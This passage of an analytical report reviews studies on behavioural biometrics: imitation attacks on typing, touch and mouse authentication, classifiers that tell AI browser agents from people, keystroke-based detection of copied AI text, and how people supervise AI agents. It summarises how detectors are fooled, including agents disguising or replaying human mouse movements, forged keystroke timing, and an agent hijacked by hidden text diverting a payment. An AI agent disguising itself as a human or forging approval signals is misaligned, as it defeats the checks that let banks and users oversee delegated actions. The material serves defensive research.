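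| Dataset and model | Baseline equal error rate | Success using simple statistics | Success using a neural network | Success when the attacker knew the type of model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people, support vector machine | 23% | 62% | 38–54% | 92% |
| 10 people, neural network | 13% | 32% | 55–69% | 82% |
| 23 people, support vector machine | 24% | 39% | 38–39% | 67% |
| 23 people, neural network | 29% | 26% | 39–41% | 59% |

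In the last column, the attacker also had data from the group of users the model was trained on. That is a lot for an attacker to know, although someone who shares a computer with the victim might obtain some of it.

The study's baselines are weak. Some of the same researchers had already reached equal error rates of 10% and 13% on these two datasets with a stronger method, which the study did not attack. Against the neural network on the larger dataset, the simplest attack succeeded 26% of the time. This was slightly less than the model's ordinary error rate, so the attack may have gained nothing over an impostor who did not try to imitate the user. The attackers' neural networks produced movements only 50 or 100 points long, shorter than the 125-event samples that Li and colleagues considered too short for a decision. Tan and colleagues conclude that, without access to the model, copying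 someone's behaviour is harder than copying a fingerprint. The results show that copying behaviour is possible, and that the attacker's chances depend heavily on how much the operator keeps secret.

Khan and colleagues report that Serwadda and Phoha used statistics from more than 3,000 computer users to generate forged typing, which raised a typing system's equal error rate from 28% to 84%. A rate above 50% means that the system tended to score the forgeries as more typical of the user than the user's own typing. The system performed poorly even before the attack, but the attack used population data rather than recordings of the victim.

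An attacker who could see when the victim pressed keys, but not which keys, had more modest success. *Obfuscating Keystroke Time Intervals to Avoid Identification and Impersonation* (Monaco and Tappert, 2016) summarises earlier work in which observing 50 keystrokes doubled the chance of acceptance, on average, compared with a zero-effort attack. Some users were much more exposed than others, and for about a tenth of users the forged samples scored at least half as high as genuine ones.

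### Several sensors at once

Extra sensors are meant to defeat imitation by making the attacker match more measurements at once. *WACA* (Acar, Aksu and colleagues, 2018) recognises a typist by the motion of a smartwatch, using 84 features from its accelerometer and gyroscope. In ordinary use by 34 people, the equal error rate was about 5% with ten seconds of typing and 1% to 2% with thirty.

In the imitation test, the attackers wore the watch and tried to type like a colleague shown in a 15-second video. They knew about the system and could replay the video as often as they liked. Given 15 seconds of typing, the system accepted them about 4% of the time, no more often than it accepted people who were not imitating anyone. The attackers succeeded most often when the system had only five seconds of data, which matters if the input to be checked is brief.

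This result is much better than those for typing rhythm and touch, but the test was easier to pass. All the attackers imitated the same victim, so the result may depend partly on that person's style. They had a video but no feedback, whereas Tey and colleagues' attackers learned after every try how close they had come. Lack of feedback cannot be the whole explanation, though, because a video was enough to defeat the touch systems. Acar and colleagues also generated forged data from other users' profiles, assuming the attacker had stolen these profiles from the server and could feed data to the system. Three versions of that attack did only slightly better than zero-effort impostors. The researchers attribute the system's resistance to the number of features and the independence of the sensors.

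The thumb-press system of 2026 measures the phone's motion and also the shape of the finger, which an imitator cannot learn. Ling and colleagues paired eight attackers with eight users, let the attackers watch how the users pressed the screen, and recorded 100 attempts from each attacker. The system accepted 0.51% of the 800 attempts, or about four. Its equal error rate against ordinary impostors was 0.27%, so imitation seems to have helped very little.

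The 0.51% rate is uncertain because it rests on only four acceptances among eight pairs. Even if every press were independent, the true rate could be as high as 1.3%. It is also a rate per press, whereas Khan and colleagues counted whole attacks, including retries. If presses were independent and the rate were 0.51%, an attacker would have a 2.5% chance of getting through at least once in five tries and a 40% chance in 100 tries. A limit on failed attempts would therefore greatly reduce an imitator's chance of getting through.

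Ling and colleagues also tested attacks that matched only half of what the touch system measures. Fake fingers that passed a check on a commercial fingerprint sensor fooled the touch system 0.90% of the time, compared with 15.73% for the sensor. In a "puppet attack", someone pressed a real user's finger to the screen while the user stayed passive, as if asleep. The fingerprint sensor accepted every such press, and the touch system accepted 0.51% of them. This test comes closer than the others to separating identity from authorisation, because the finger belonged to the right person but that person had not chosen to press anything. It does not cover a user who willingly presses the screen without reading it.

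### Training on synthetic attacks, and other defences

To defend against generated data, Agrawal and colleagues trained touch systems on artificial examples of both genuine and impostor swipes, so that the systems would accept a narrower range of swipes as each user's. The main dataset had 117 people, and each decision used five swipes.

Without the defence, the systems accepted 7% to 12% of ordinary impostors, depending on the method. The defence reduced acceptance of forgeries based on population averages from 24–34% to 9–20%, and of random data from 9–27% to 4–23%. A bank still could not rely on a system that accepts up to a fifth of forgeries made without knowledge of the customer. The researchers left attackers who hold the victim's samples, and those who imitate the victim live, to future work. They also found that people from other datasets got past the systems more often than people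 from the same dataset, which suggests that many published baselines are too optimistic.

Tan and colleagues propose a way to detect an attacker who has prepared for a particular model. The system switches at random between two types of model, a support vector machine and a neural network, and compares how often each raises an alarm. On the smaller dataset, an attack prepared for the support vector machine cut that model's alarm rate from 41% to 8%, while the neural network's rose from 30% to 66%. On the larger dataset, the pattern was less clear because both models' alarm rates rose. The models also raised alarms on 30% to 48% of the legitimate user's movements, so they would need to be far better before anyone could deploy the method.

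Users can also disguise their behaviour before anyone records it. Monaco and Tappert delayed keystrokes at random by around 25 milliseconds, too little for the typist to notice, and reduced identification accuracy by 20%. The delay protects users from observers on the web, but it would also make it harder for a bank to recognise their typing rhythm.

Hardly any of these defences were tested against an attacker who knew about them and adapted. Acar and colleagues came closest, since their imitators knew that the watch was measuring them but had not practised against the system. Ling and colleagues' attackers copied what they could see of a press. Agrawal and colleagues used forgeries that were not adapted to the synthetic training, and Tan and colleagues did not test their detector on someone who expected the models to switch. The low success rates are therefore evidence about attackers who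 use methods from before the defence existed.

A system could counter replayed and generated input by checking that it comes from a physical keyboard, mouse or screen. Tey and colleagues warned in a 2013 footnote that without such a check an automated system could deliver the desired typing pattern, but they treated the problem as outside their scope. None of the other experiments tested such a check either. This check would address Agrawal and colleagues' minimal and moderate grades, in which the attacker injects data, but it would not stop a robot that touches the screen or a flatmate who has practised imitating the user.

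## Measurements comparing AI agents with people in the browser

Delegated agents don't need to pass as their users, and most do little to appear human. In 2026, several teams recorded agents and people using web pages and trained software to tell them apart, often with almost no errors. Most of the difference comes from how agents deliver their clicks and keystrokes. A bank that recognises an agent this way still doesn't know whether its customer is supervising it.

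### Seven agents and 56 students

In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) had seven agents and 56 undergraduates use a website built for the study, which recorded everything they did. Five agents were commercial (OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Atlas, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet and Meta's Manus) and two, Browser Use and Skyvern, were open source. The tasks were booking a flight, adding keyboards to a shopping basket, and reading a forum thread and posting a summary. Each agent made 1,000 trials, split evenly between the tasks. The students did each task three times on their own computers, which should have produced 504 sessions, but the paper reports 546.

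The researchers computed 50 behavioural features for each session, covering typing, scrolling and mouse use. They also recorded 418 features of the browser and computer, such as screen size, fonts and time zone. They then trained a classifier to sort sessions into eight classes, one for each agent and one for people, and measured its performance with the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

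For Manus, precision is the share of sessions labelled "Manus" that came from Manus, and recall is the share of Manus's sessions that received that label. F1 is high only when both are high.

The F1 score was 0.9994 with behavioural features alone, 0.82 with browser features alone, and 1.0000 with both. The test set must have held about 1,500 sessions, so a score of 0.9994 amounts to roughly one mistake.

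Browser features did worse because Atlas, Browser Use and Claude ran on the same test computers, where their browser features looked identical. None of the students' browsers matched an agent's, but the students used their own machines, and Wang and colleagues warn against assuming that such matches would not occur in practice. They probably would, because Claude for Chrome is a browser extension, and a bank would see much the same browser whether the customer or the agent was clicking.

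### How the agents typed, scrolled and clicked

Several agents barely typed. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet pasted their text, and Claude usually changed the contents of a field directly. Browser Use, Manus and Skyvern pressed keys one at a time, but with average gaps under 10 milliseconds, compared with about 120 for the students. The students' timing also varied far more, and they often pressed the next key before releasing the last. Correcting mistakes was a less reliable sign of a person, because Manus and Skyvern used the delete key about as often as the students did.

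An agent's typing can also depend on its instructions. The forum task told visitors to type their reply, not paste it. Only Claude changed its method in response, switching to individual keystrokes at a speed no person could reach.

The agents scrolled in jumps. Some went straight to the part of the page they needed, which suggests that they were reading its underlying code. Others scrolled down in short bursts, as if processing a new screenshot after each step. Most scrolled less than the students, and less variably, but ChatGPT Agent scrolled further and for longer than the students on average.

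Mouse movement separated people from agents most clearly. A student's pointer moved across the screen in a continuous curve, while an agent's appeared at the target and clicked. In *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), a comparison of six agents, most agents also favoured the keyboard over the mouse, but Skyvern's mix of key presses and mouse movements looked human. That comparison used session totals, which can look human even when the individual movements do not.

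These measurements take time to accumulate. In *FP-Agent*, the behavioural classifier kept improving for about three minutes, and the combined classifier for about one minute. Most agents finished a task within three minutes, so if a bank relied on behaviour alone, its classifier might not reach full accuracy until after the agent had paid the bill.

Wang and colleagues also tested the free controls that Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, offers for blocking AI bots. Those controls fully blocked only Manus, probably because it identifies itself, while the researchers' classifier detected all seven agents. The comparison favoured the classifier, because the researchers had trained it on those same seven agents, while Cloudflare's free controls are aimed largely at crawlers, the programs that collect web pages in bulk.

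### Whether the classifier had already met the people it was tested on

A random split can flatter these results too, if one person's sessions fall in both the training and the test data. Wang and colleagues describe a plain split, with 80% of sessions for training and 20% for testing, and mention no step that kept each student's sessions together. If the split was random and each student contributed nine sessions, the chance that all nine landed on the same side is

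0.8⁹ + 0.2⁹ ≈ 0.13.

About 87% of the students, or 48 or 49 of the 56, would then have had sessions on both sides.

This problem matters less here than it would for a system that recognises individuals. A student's typing differs far more from an agent's than from another student's, so the classifier had little need to rely on individual students' typing patterns. The browser features are more vulnerable, because a classifier could identify students just by learning which laptops were theirs.

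In *Proof-of-Agentness*, Xu and Li (2026) recorded twelve people, three agents and several conventional bots shopping for the same three kinds of product on a test website. They trained four classifiers on eight of the people and two of the products, then tested them on the other four people and the remaining product, rotating the products. All four classifiers correctly identified all 24 human visits and mistook no bot or agent for a person. Their only errors were confusing bots with agents. The finding that people look different from software therefore held in a stricter test, on people and a product the classifiers had not seen, but the test was small. With 24 independent visits, the true share of people mistaken for software could be as high as 12%, and it could be higher here because the visits came from only four people and so were not independent. The agents were also the same in training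 and testing.

Changing the task had a larger effect. Wang and colleagues retrained their classifier on two tasks at a time and tested it on the third:

| Task kept out of training | F1, behaviour only | F1, behaviour and browser |
|---|---|---|
| Forum reply | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Keyboard shopping | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Flight booking | 0.63 | 0.97 |

These scores cover all eight classes, so they include cases where the classifier confused one agent with another. Those errors would matter less to a bank than mistaking an agent for a customer. Even so, a classifier trained on shopping and forums may do much worse on a payment form. Browser features restored most of the accuracy, but the agents ran in the same test environments throughout, and a bank could not count on that consistency.

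*On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) examines both a client's browser and the way the client sets up its connection to a website. These network signals might help, but Xu and Li found that bots and agents using the same tools had identical connection signatures, and that the signature of ordinary Chrome matched those of several automated set-ups.

The students are a narrow sample too. In the combined classifier, the most important behavioural feature was whether the session contained a paste. Many people paste an account number from a bill or let a password manager fill in a field. Others use dictation, or navigate entirely by keyboard because they cannot use a mouse. None of these studies reports how often its classifier would mistake such people for agents.

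### A detector that only knows humans and bots

Many detectors sort visitors into two groups, human and bot. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), from the Technical University of Munich and the company Kontext, tested how such detectors classify an AI agent. They recorded 1,025 sessions in which Anthropic's Claude operated Chrome through Playwright, a widely used browser automation tool that lets a program operate a browser without a physical mouse or keyboard. Claude's ten tasks included filling in forms, logging in, and reading Wikipedia.

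The researchers trained four kinds of model on human recordings and simulated bots, then gave them the agent sessions. Three of the four took a large share of the agents for people:

- a basic neural network: 39.1%
- SAINT, a more elaborate neural network: 34.5%
- a random forest: 30.0%
- XGBoost, which also combines many decision trees: 0%

The researchers retrained the models with "agent" as a third class. In 30 runs using three types of model, the retrained models identified every agent session in the test data. Each run's test data included about 154 agent sessions, so a run without errors is still compatible with a true detection rate of 97.6%.

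Choudhary and colleagues conclude that the problem was having only two labels, and they attribute XGBoost's success to coincidental features, such as the absence of scrolling data. Their experiment doesn't quite establish this, because adding the third class also put agents into the training data for the first time. The improvement may be due as much to the new examples as to the new label. The researchers accept that a two-way detector trained with agents labelled as bots would classify them as bots. But it could not distinguish a customer's shopping assistant from a program testing stolen passwords, which a bank that permits delegation would need to do.

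The human and agent recordings also covered different activities. The human recordings came from a public collection of more than 14,000 sessions in which people solved CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. These people used only a mouse and didn't type, scroll or move between pages, while Claude did all three. A classifier could have scored perfectly by labelling every session that included typing as an agent's.

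Choudhary and colleagues checked for this by removing the features most closely tied to the task, including all those about typing and scrolling. The models still detected every agent, so those features were not necessary for detection. But some of the remaining features also depend on the task. For example, the rate of mouse movement is presumably higher when someone is solving a visual puzzle than when they are reading an encyclopaedia. Xu and Li's experiment is smaller but more convincing on this point, because people and software did the same shopping.

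### Automation leaves the trace

Choudhary and colleagues expected to detect agents by their rhythm, because a language model reads the page, pauses to decide what to do, and then acts in a quick burst. They designed four features to capture this rhythm, then removed features one at a time to see which ones the detector needed. All four could be removed without any loss in agent detection. Two simple measures of mouse activity were enough to detect every agent, although distinguishing people from bots required more measures.

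The distinguishing signal came from Playwright, the browser automation tool that delivered Claude's input. A person using a physical mouse or scroll wheel produces a dense, irregular stream of small movements. Browser automation issues a command to click, so much of that stream is missing. The detector was therefore recognising the tool, and it would presumably respond the same way to a simple script that used Playwright as Claude did.

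This is close to testing whether input came from a physical device, which the experiments on imitating one particular user did not do. Choudhary and colleagues also recorded 1,274 sessions in which the agent disguised its mouse movements, including 524 that replayed recordings of real people. The simulated attacker knew which features the detector measured but could not inspect its model, and had to act through Playwright. The detector caught every session. So a copied movement that might pass an identity check can still fail a check on how the input reached the page.

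The test did not include agents that control a computer by other means, and Choudhary and colleagues expect such agents would probably escape their detector. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues, 2026) found that agents differ less from people when they are built to look human.

An agent's behaviour gives some indication of which model is behind it. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) ran 14 language models through the same automation software on Wikipedia and Amazon, and trained a classifier to identify the model from its actions and their timing. Timing was the strongest clue. The F1 score was 96% for the most recognisable model on one set of tasks and 45% for the least recognisable on another, while guessing would be right about 7% of the time.

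These results are compatible with the Munich finding, because Lugoloobi and colleagues compared agents only with one another. When every agent uses the same automation software, the remaining differences must come mostly from the models. But when the researchers tested a trained classifier on agents running on different automation software, its accuracy fell almost to chance. Training on both kinds of software brought the F1 score back to 0.74–0.81.

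A bank that kept a profile of each agent product would therefore need to keep updating it, as it must for customers, whose typing drifts in the weeks after enrolment. An agent's behaviour may change suddenly when its developer updates the software. Wang and colleagues saw ChatGPT Agent's browser features change during their study and thought changes to the product were probably the cause.

### People who look like agents

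The opposite mistake is the one most likely to affect a supervisor. In 2026 Akamai, which sells bot detection and so has a commercial interest in solving the problem, published experiments on recognising agents from a small number of mouse events. Akamai compares mouse events to words, since one word reveals little about who wrote a sentence but a few words and the pauses between them can reveal a good deal. It trained a transformer, the same general type of model as a language model, to weigh each event in a short sequence against all the others.

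In Akamai's data, agents went directly from one point to the next, often with gaps of two or three seconds in mouse activity. The human sessions that the model wrongly flagged as agents tended to come from people who opened a page, clicked one link and left. Akamai calls these genuine edge cases and expects richer training to reduce them.

Human sessions that resemble an agent's would be common in delegated payments. A customer who opens the bank's page, checks the payee, clicks "approve" and leaves produces almost exactly the pattern that Akamai's model misclassified as an agent. Staying longer helps only if the customer does something the page can record. Reading the payment details for thirty seconds adds a long pause, which could also look like an agent waiting for its model to respond.

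The participants in *FP-Agent*, *Proof-of-Agentness* and the Munich study did whole tasks by hand, which left plenty of movement to measure. The results show that a website can usually recognise a person who is doing the work. None of the three studies tested whether it can recognise a person who has delegated the work and returns for one click.

### Detecting software and confirming a supervisor

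In the bill-paying case, a detector that labels the four minutes of form-filling as "agent" is correct. The customer delegated the task to an agent, so the bank would expect this result if everything were in order.

The bank would expect the same behaviour if the customer had left the building, a flatmate had typed the instruction or hidden text had diverted the payment, because the same software would press the same button in the same way.

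Suppose other evidence gives the bank 90% confidence that its customer is supervising, and the detector labels 99% of agent sessions correctly whether or not anyone is watching. After the detector reports an agent, the probability that the customer is supervising is

(0.90 × 0.99) / (0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.99) = 0.90.

The detector has not changed the bank's estimate. Raising its accuracy to 100% wouldn't help, because the accuracy cancels out. The agent's input would be evidence of supervision only if it differed depending on whether the user was supervising.

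A supervised agent's behaviour might differ a little from an unsupervised one's. An agent that stops before a payment and waits for its user to confirm would leave a gap, and the length of that gap might vary with the user's reaction. But a slow page or a busy model would also leave a gap, so even a clear gap would show only that the agent waited for something. The published studies did not compare supervised agents with unsupervised ones, so they cannot settle whether this signal is usable. Wang and colleagues removed the moments at which a supervisor would normally act. Their flight-booking prompt told agents "do not wait for my permission to proceed with any steps", and their forum prompt gave advance permission to post.

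A "human" label would not show who is in control either. If it appeared partway through an agent's task, the customer or someone else could have taken over, or the agent could be imitating a person. A bank that blocked everything resembling an agent would also give the makers of legitimate agents a reason to disguise them, and would then lose a signal that currently works well.

Xu and Li instead consider websites that welcome agents but want to keep out simple scripts. They propose asking a client for evidence that a language model is taking part. One of their tests is a reading-comprehension question about a report of several hundred words. Eight language models answered 96.5% of these questions correctly, compared with 21% and 4% for two simple scripts. The test is useful to a shop overwhelmed by junk orders, but it doesn't show whose instructions the model is following, because a model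 hijacked by hidden text could answer just as well.

Detection could still help a bank decide which behaviour to score. Lee and Elmore's *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* describes sessions, on websites that use Cloudflare's detection, in which behaviour shifts from human to agent and back. If the bank could find where those shifts happen, it could compare only the human stretches with the customer's profile, keep the agent's input out of that profile, and notice when an agent was acting without the customer having said that one would.

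Finding where control passes between a person and an agent is harder than labelling a whole session. *FP-Agent*, *Proof-of-Agentness* and the Munich study all gave one label to each visit, and none included a handover partway through. In the bill-paying case, the customer only types a password at the start. A detector that needs a minute or more of behaviour would have to recognise a person from those few seconds of typing, and a second system would then have to decide whether that person was the customer. If both succeeded, the bank would know only that its customer was at the keyboard when the errand began, four minutes before the payment.

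## What formal analysis says input timing can prove

Suppose the bank can isolate the few seconds in which a person typed the payee's account number, and the rhythm matches its customer's. The customer may have got the number from the electricity bill, the agent's chat window or a caller posing as the electricity company, and would type it in much the same way in each case.

Condrey (2026) states this problem mathematically in *On the Insecurity of Keystroke-Based AI Authorship Detection*. The paper is about students who submit AI-written essays, but the argument applies to other uses of typing as evidence. Timing can show that a person typed a text, but not where the text came from.

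### People who type out an AI's words

Simple automation is easy to detect because human typing is much more uneven. Condrey measures unevenness by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between keystrokes by the average gap. For example, gaps that average 200 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 180 give a value of 0.9. A threshold of 0.269 correctly separated all 13,000 sessions of human typing from all 5,000 simulated sessions of automated input.

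Condrey then applied this threshold to people copying text, starting with data from *Keystroke Dynamics Against Academic Dishonesty in the Age of LLMs* (Kundu, Mehta and colleagues, 2024), which recorded students answering questions first on their own and then with ChatGPT. In the 34 sessions where students copied out AI text, the measure averaged 0.991, almost the same as the 0.987 for the 13,000 ordinary sessions, and all 34 passed as human. Condrey added copying sessions from two other datasets, for a total of 879, and all of those passed too. The added sessions strengthen the result less than their number suggests, because Condrey describes only the 34 as copies of AI text, and 800 of the others came from a single collection of phone typing.

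The label "human" was correct every time because a person had typed the text, but a teacher would be wrong to take it to mean that the student had written the essay. In the same paper, software-generated timing also passed as human at least 99.8% of the time, so even concluding that a person typed the text requires knowing that the keystrokes were real.

### When timing carries no information

Mutual information measures how much, on average, learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A teacher who thinks a student is equally likely to have composed or copied an essay has one bit of uncertainty. A test that was always right would remove all of it. A test that was right 90% of the time for both kinds of essay would remove about 0.53 bits, and a test that flagged both kinds equally often would remove none.

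Condrey proves that, under certain assumptions, keystroke timing supplies none:

I(f(τ); provenance | s, M) = 0

- I is the mutual information between the two items on either side of the semicolon.
- τ is the record of when the person pressed each key.
- f is any procedure that turns the record into features, and f(τ) is the result.
- Provenance is either "composed" or "copied".
- s is the sequence of characters typed.
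- M is the typist's motor model, meaning that person's physical habits of typing.
- The vertical bar means "given", so the formula compares the same person composing and copying the same characters.

The proof makes three assumptions:

1. The detector sees only timing, and not the typist's thoughts, gaze or revision history.
2. For a given text and typist, the gaps between keystrokes have the same probability distribution whether the person is composing or copying.
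3. The copier types the same characters that someone composing the text would have typed.

Under the second assumption, composing and copying are equally likely to produce any given timing record, so the record carries no information about which one happened. A better classifier would not help, because features computed from the record cannot contain information that the record lacks (the data processing inequality).

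The second assumption comes close to stating the conclusion outright. Condrey calls it idealised and accepts that people pause longer when composing, but argues that the difference is too small to be useful. The paper expresses the difference as Cohen's d, the distance between two averages divided by their standard deviation. It gives a d of 1.28 for fixed phrases and 0.14 for the students' ChatGPT answers. If the measure follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, and composing and copying are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

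Φ(−d/2),

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. That comes to 26.1% for a d of 1.28 and 47.2% for a d of 0.14, compared with 50% for guessing. Condrey attributes the 1.28 to Kundu and colleagues, but their paper does not report it.

These error rates apply only to a detector that uses a single measure of unevenness. A detector that uses more of the timing record could make fewer errors.

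### Composing and copying leave different pauses

Two months later, Condrey (2026) proposed such a detector in *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification*. It compares each pause with the difficulty of the text that follows. People tend to pause longer before an unusual word or a complicated clause when they are composing, because they have to think of what comes next, whereas someone copying already has the text in front of them. Condrey measures the relationship with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the longest pauses always come before the hardest text and about 0 if pauses and difficulty are unrelated. The paper gives correlations of 0.35 to 0.55 for composing and under 0.15 for copying.

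These figures come largely from different datasets, with different people and tasks, so composing may not explain the whole gap. Condrey accepts that a study should test the same people both composing and copying. The paper's own classifier, tested on essays by 4,971 writers, would rank a random genuine session above a random fake one 83% of the time. But the fakes Condrey lists are copy-pasting and three kinds of forged or imitated timing, so the 83% does not measure how well the method detects someone copying by hand.

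Experiments in which the same students both compose and copy text provide better evidence. In *LLM-Assisted Cheating Detection in Korean Language via Keystrokes* (Roh, Kumar and Ngo, 2025), 69 students wrote their own answers, paraphrased ChatGPT's answers and retyped ChatGPT's answers word for word. The researchers trained classifiers on some of the students and tested them on the others. The classifiers recognised 94% to 100% of the retyped work and 71% to 87% of the paraphrased work, depending on the classifier and the features used. They correctly labelled 83% to 95% of the students' own work, so at worst about one honest student in six would face a false accusation.

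*Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics* (Mehta, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) analysed the same 34-person copying dataset in which Condrey found that every copying session passed as human. Its best classifier separated copied answers from the students' own with an F1 score of 0.91, although it also used features of the text, such as spelling mistakes and word length. A neural network that used only the keys and their timing scored 0.82. On a separate group of 90 students who paraphrased ChatGPT, the first classifier scored only 0.76, while the network scored 0.87.

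These results are compatible with Condrey's 34 out of 34, because Condrey's threshold separates people from automation, while the other two teams trained their systems to separate composing from copying.

Neither experiment tests the theorem's second assumption exactly. The students' own answers were different texts from ChatGPT's, so a classifier may have responded partly to the wording. In the 34-person dataset, the students also did their own writing first, so practice or fatigue may have affected their later typing. Classifiers that used the timing of individual keys also generalised poorly. Their accuracy fell below 72% when Roh and colleagues trained them on simple questions and tested them on demanding ones, or the reverse.

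### Whether Condrey's two papers conflict

January's theorem also covers cognitive features, although Condrey writes in the March paper that its zero result "does not extend to cognitive features" because the pauses depend on the content of the text. The theorem already takes the text s as given, and anyone who has s can calculate how difficult each word is. For a fixed text, the correlation between pauses and difficulty is therefore one of the features f(τ) that the theorem covers. If composing and copying the same text produce different correlations, the theorem's second assumption is false and the theorem does not apply. The two papers are mathematically compatible, but the evidence in the March paper suggests that the January paper relies on a false assumption.

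They also differ on how useful the evidence is. The March paper reports an effect size of 1.82 for the correlation, which corresponds to a minimum error rate of about 18% under the January paper's formula. That is too high to justify accusing a student, but the correlation would still be useful alongside other evidence. Condrey accepts that someone who had memorised a text and practised typing it could plausibly produce the right pauses.

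The two papers contradict each other more directly about earlier research. In January, Condrey wrote that existing studies, including Mehta and colleagues' study, had tested their detectors only against pasted or injected text. In March, Condrey cited that same study for F1 scores above 97% in distinguishing genuine composition from copied AI text. The January statement is wrong, because students in the study did retype ChatGPT's answers. The March figure is misleading because it comes from four pooled datasets, and most participants were in the two that involved no AI text.

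Both papers give Condrey's affiliation as Writerslogic, a company, and the January paper mentions experience building keystroke-analysis systems. The January paper criticises products that rely on timing alone, and the March paper proposes an alternative, so Condrey has a commercial interest in both arguments. This is a reason for caution about the effect sizes, which depend on Condrey's choice of datasets, but not about the proof, which readers can check for themselves.

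A bank could make little use of the difference between composing and copying. Roh and colleagues' main test pooled six answers of at least 100 words from each student, and Condrey estimated the correlation's statistical power for documents of more than 1,500 words. The instruction to pay the electricity bill is nine words long. Customers also have to copy account numbers when making legitimate payments. Condrey's design would also make it harder to identify the customer, because it rounds keystroke times to 5 milliseconds to protect the typist's privacy.

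### What a genuine tap shows about attention

Similar reasoning applies to a tap on an "approve" button, even though a tap contains no text. If attentive and inattentive customers produce the same taps, a tap carries no information about whether the customer is paying attention.

Suppose the bank estimates a probability of only 0.9 that its customer is following the payment, because people who supervise agents sometimes stop paying attention. Suppose also that attentive and inattentive customers are equally likely to give a genuine tap when the app asks for one. Under Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, that likelihood cancels out, as the agent detector's accuracy did, and the estimate stays at 0.9. The tap may make the bank more confident that its customer is holding the phone, but not that the customer knows where the money is going.

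To change that estimate, the bank needs a response that attentive customers give more often than inattentive ones. For example, the app could hide the payee's name and ask the customer which company is about to receive the money. Condrey's January paper suggests similar questions for essay writers, such as asking them to summarise their argument so far. If 90% of attentive customers and 30% of inattentive ones answered correctly, a correct answer would have a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.30 = 3. A probability of 0.9 is the same as odds of 9 to 1, and Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio:

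9 × 3 = 27.

Odds of 27 to 1 are a probability of 27/28, or about 0.964. The chance that the customer is not paying attention has fallen from 10% to 3.6%. The effect of a likelihood ratio also depends on the bank's starting estimate:

| Likelihood ratio | Starting from 90% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 75% | 25% |
| 1 | 90% | 50% |
| 3 | 96.4% | 75% |
| 10 | 98.9% | 90.9% |

A ratio below 1 is evidence against attention. A tap made before anyone could have read the payment details might have such a ratio.

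Two correct answers would raise the odds to 81 to 1 only if an inattentive customer's two answers were independent of each other. They might not be, because a customer who pays the same company every month could answer both questions from memory.

The ratio of 3 is only an illustration. Laboratory tests of typing, touch and mouse movement compare users with impostors or with software, so they do not provide a likelihood ratio for attention.

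### Who records the input

The calculation for a tap assumed that the tap was genuine, but the bank receives only a message reporting one. According to Condrey's January paper, a typing detector must assume that the browser software records the keystrokes faithfully, that the record belongs to the submitted text, and that nothing alters the record on the way. All three assumptions hold when a student copies an essay by typing it out, so more reliable recording would not expose the copying.

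An agent on the customer's own computer could break these conditions if it can control the software that records the input. In the payee question, suppose that whenever the customer is inattentive, there is a 50% chance that software on the device supplies the correct answer. The share of inattentive cases with a correct answer rises from 30% to

0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 30% = 65%.

The likelihood ratio falls from 3 to about 1.4 (0.90/0.65), so a correct answer raises the bank's estimate only from 90% to about 92.6%.

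A classifier can detect some forged records, but it may need training on similar ones. Mehta and colleagues designed their system assuming that students could not tamper with the recording, but they also tested it on forged records. Two of their three detectors missed more than 93% of the forgeries, then caught all of them after retraining on forged examples. The third caught them all without retraining. The researchers warn that these results may not hold for other kinds of forgery.

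Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) prove in *I-HITL* that a service cannot establish a person's approval if every channel between them runs through a device the agent controls, so proof of approval requires a separate trusted device. A bank that wanted to use behavioural evidence would have to record the behaviour on that device too, because a trusted phone cannot verify keystrokes that the customer typed on a laptop. Designs with a separate approval step could collect a tap or PIN entry on such a device.

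Condrey notes that a computer's security chip could prevent forged timing by sealing the time of each keystroke, but it could not stop someone from copying text by hand. A trusted phone has a similar limit. It could establish that someone pressed "approve", and a behavioural match could support the claim that it was the customer, but the tap could still be equally likely whether or not the customer was paying attention (a likelihood ratio of 1).

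## Studies of people supervising AI agents

Researchers can test whether attentive and inattentive supervisors behave differently by planting an error in an agent's work and comparing the behaviour of supervisors who catch it with that of supervisors who miss it. None of the experiments so far involved a bank payment. Most participants supervised agents that write code or use websites, so applying the results to the bill-paying case takes some inference.

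### A coding agent that was sometimes wrong

*Looks Fine to Me* begins with interviews of 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its output without evaluating it. One described long exchanges with an agent in which they mostly answered "yes" or "no" or asked it to fix whatever had failed. Another scrolled through YouTube while the agent worked. Some had decided that the task wasn't worth checking. Others did not realise that they had stopped checking until something went wrong, such as an AI citing an article that did not exist.

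The researchers then had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that the study's automated checks missed, and in two it visibly failed those checks. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality. Smart glasses recorded their gaze, a watch recorded heart and breathing signals, and software logged their typing, cursor movements and messages to the agent.

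Participants left 43 of 71 silent defects (61%) unfixed. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they had not, so a bank would probably learn very little by asking a customer "Are you sure?"

One task was to calculate a member's total charges minus refunds. The agent's code ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal the mistake, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

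In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did at least one check beyond the required one. In 23 cases they made only generic checks, such as asking the agent to check its own code. In 40 they examined a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that could expose the defect. In five of those 35, the participant did not recognise what the evidence meant. All 65 cases would have counted as supervision in a log that recorded only whether someone had checked the code, although participants fixed just 28 defects.

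### Which signals separated good supervision from poor

| Measure, silent-defect tasks | Defect fixed | Defect missed |
|---|---|---|
| Average time on the task | 10.8 minutes | 5.8 minutes |
| Share of time without typing | 62% | 43% |
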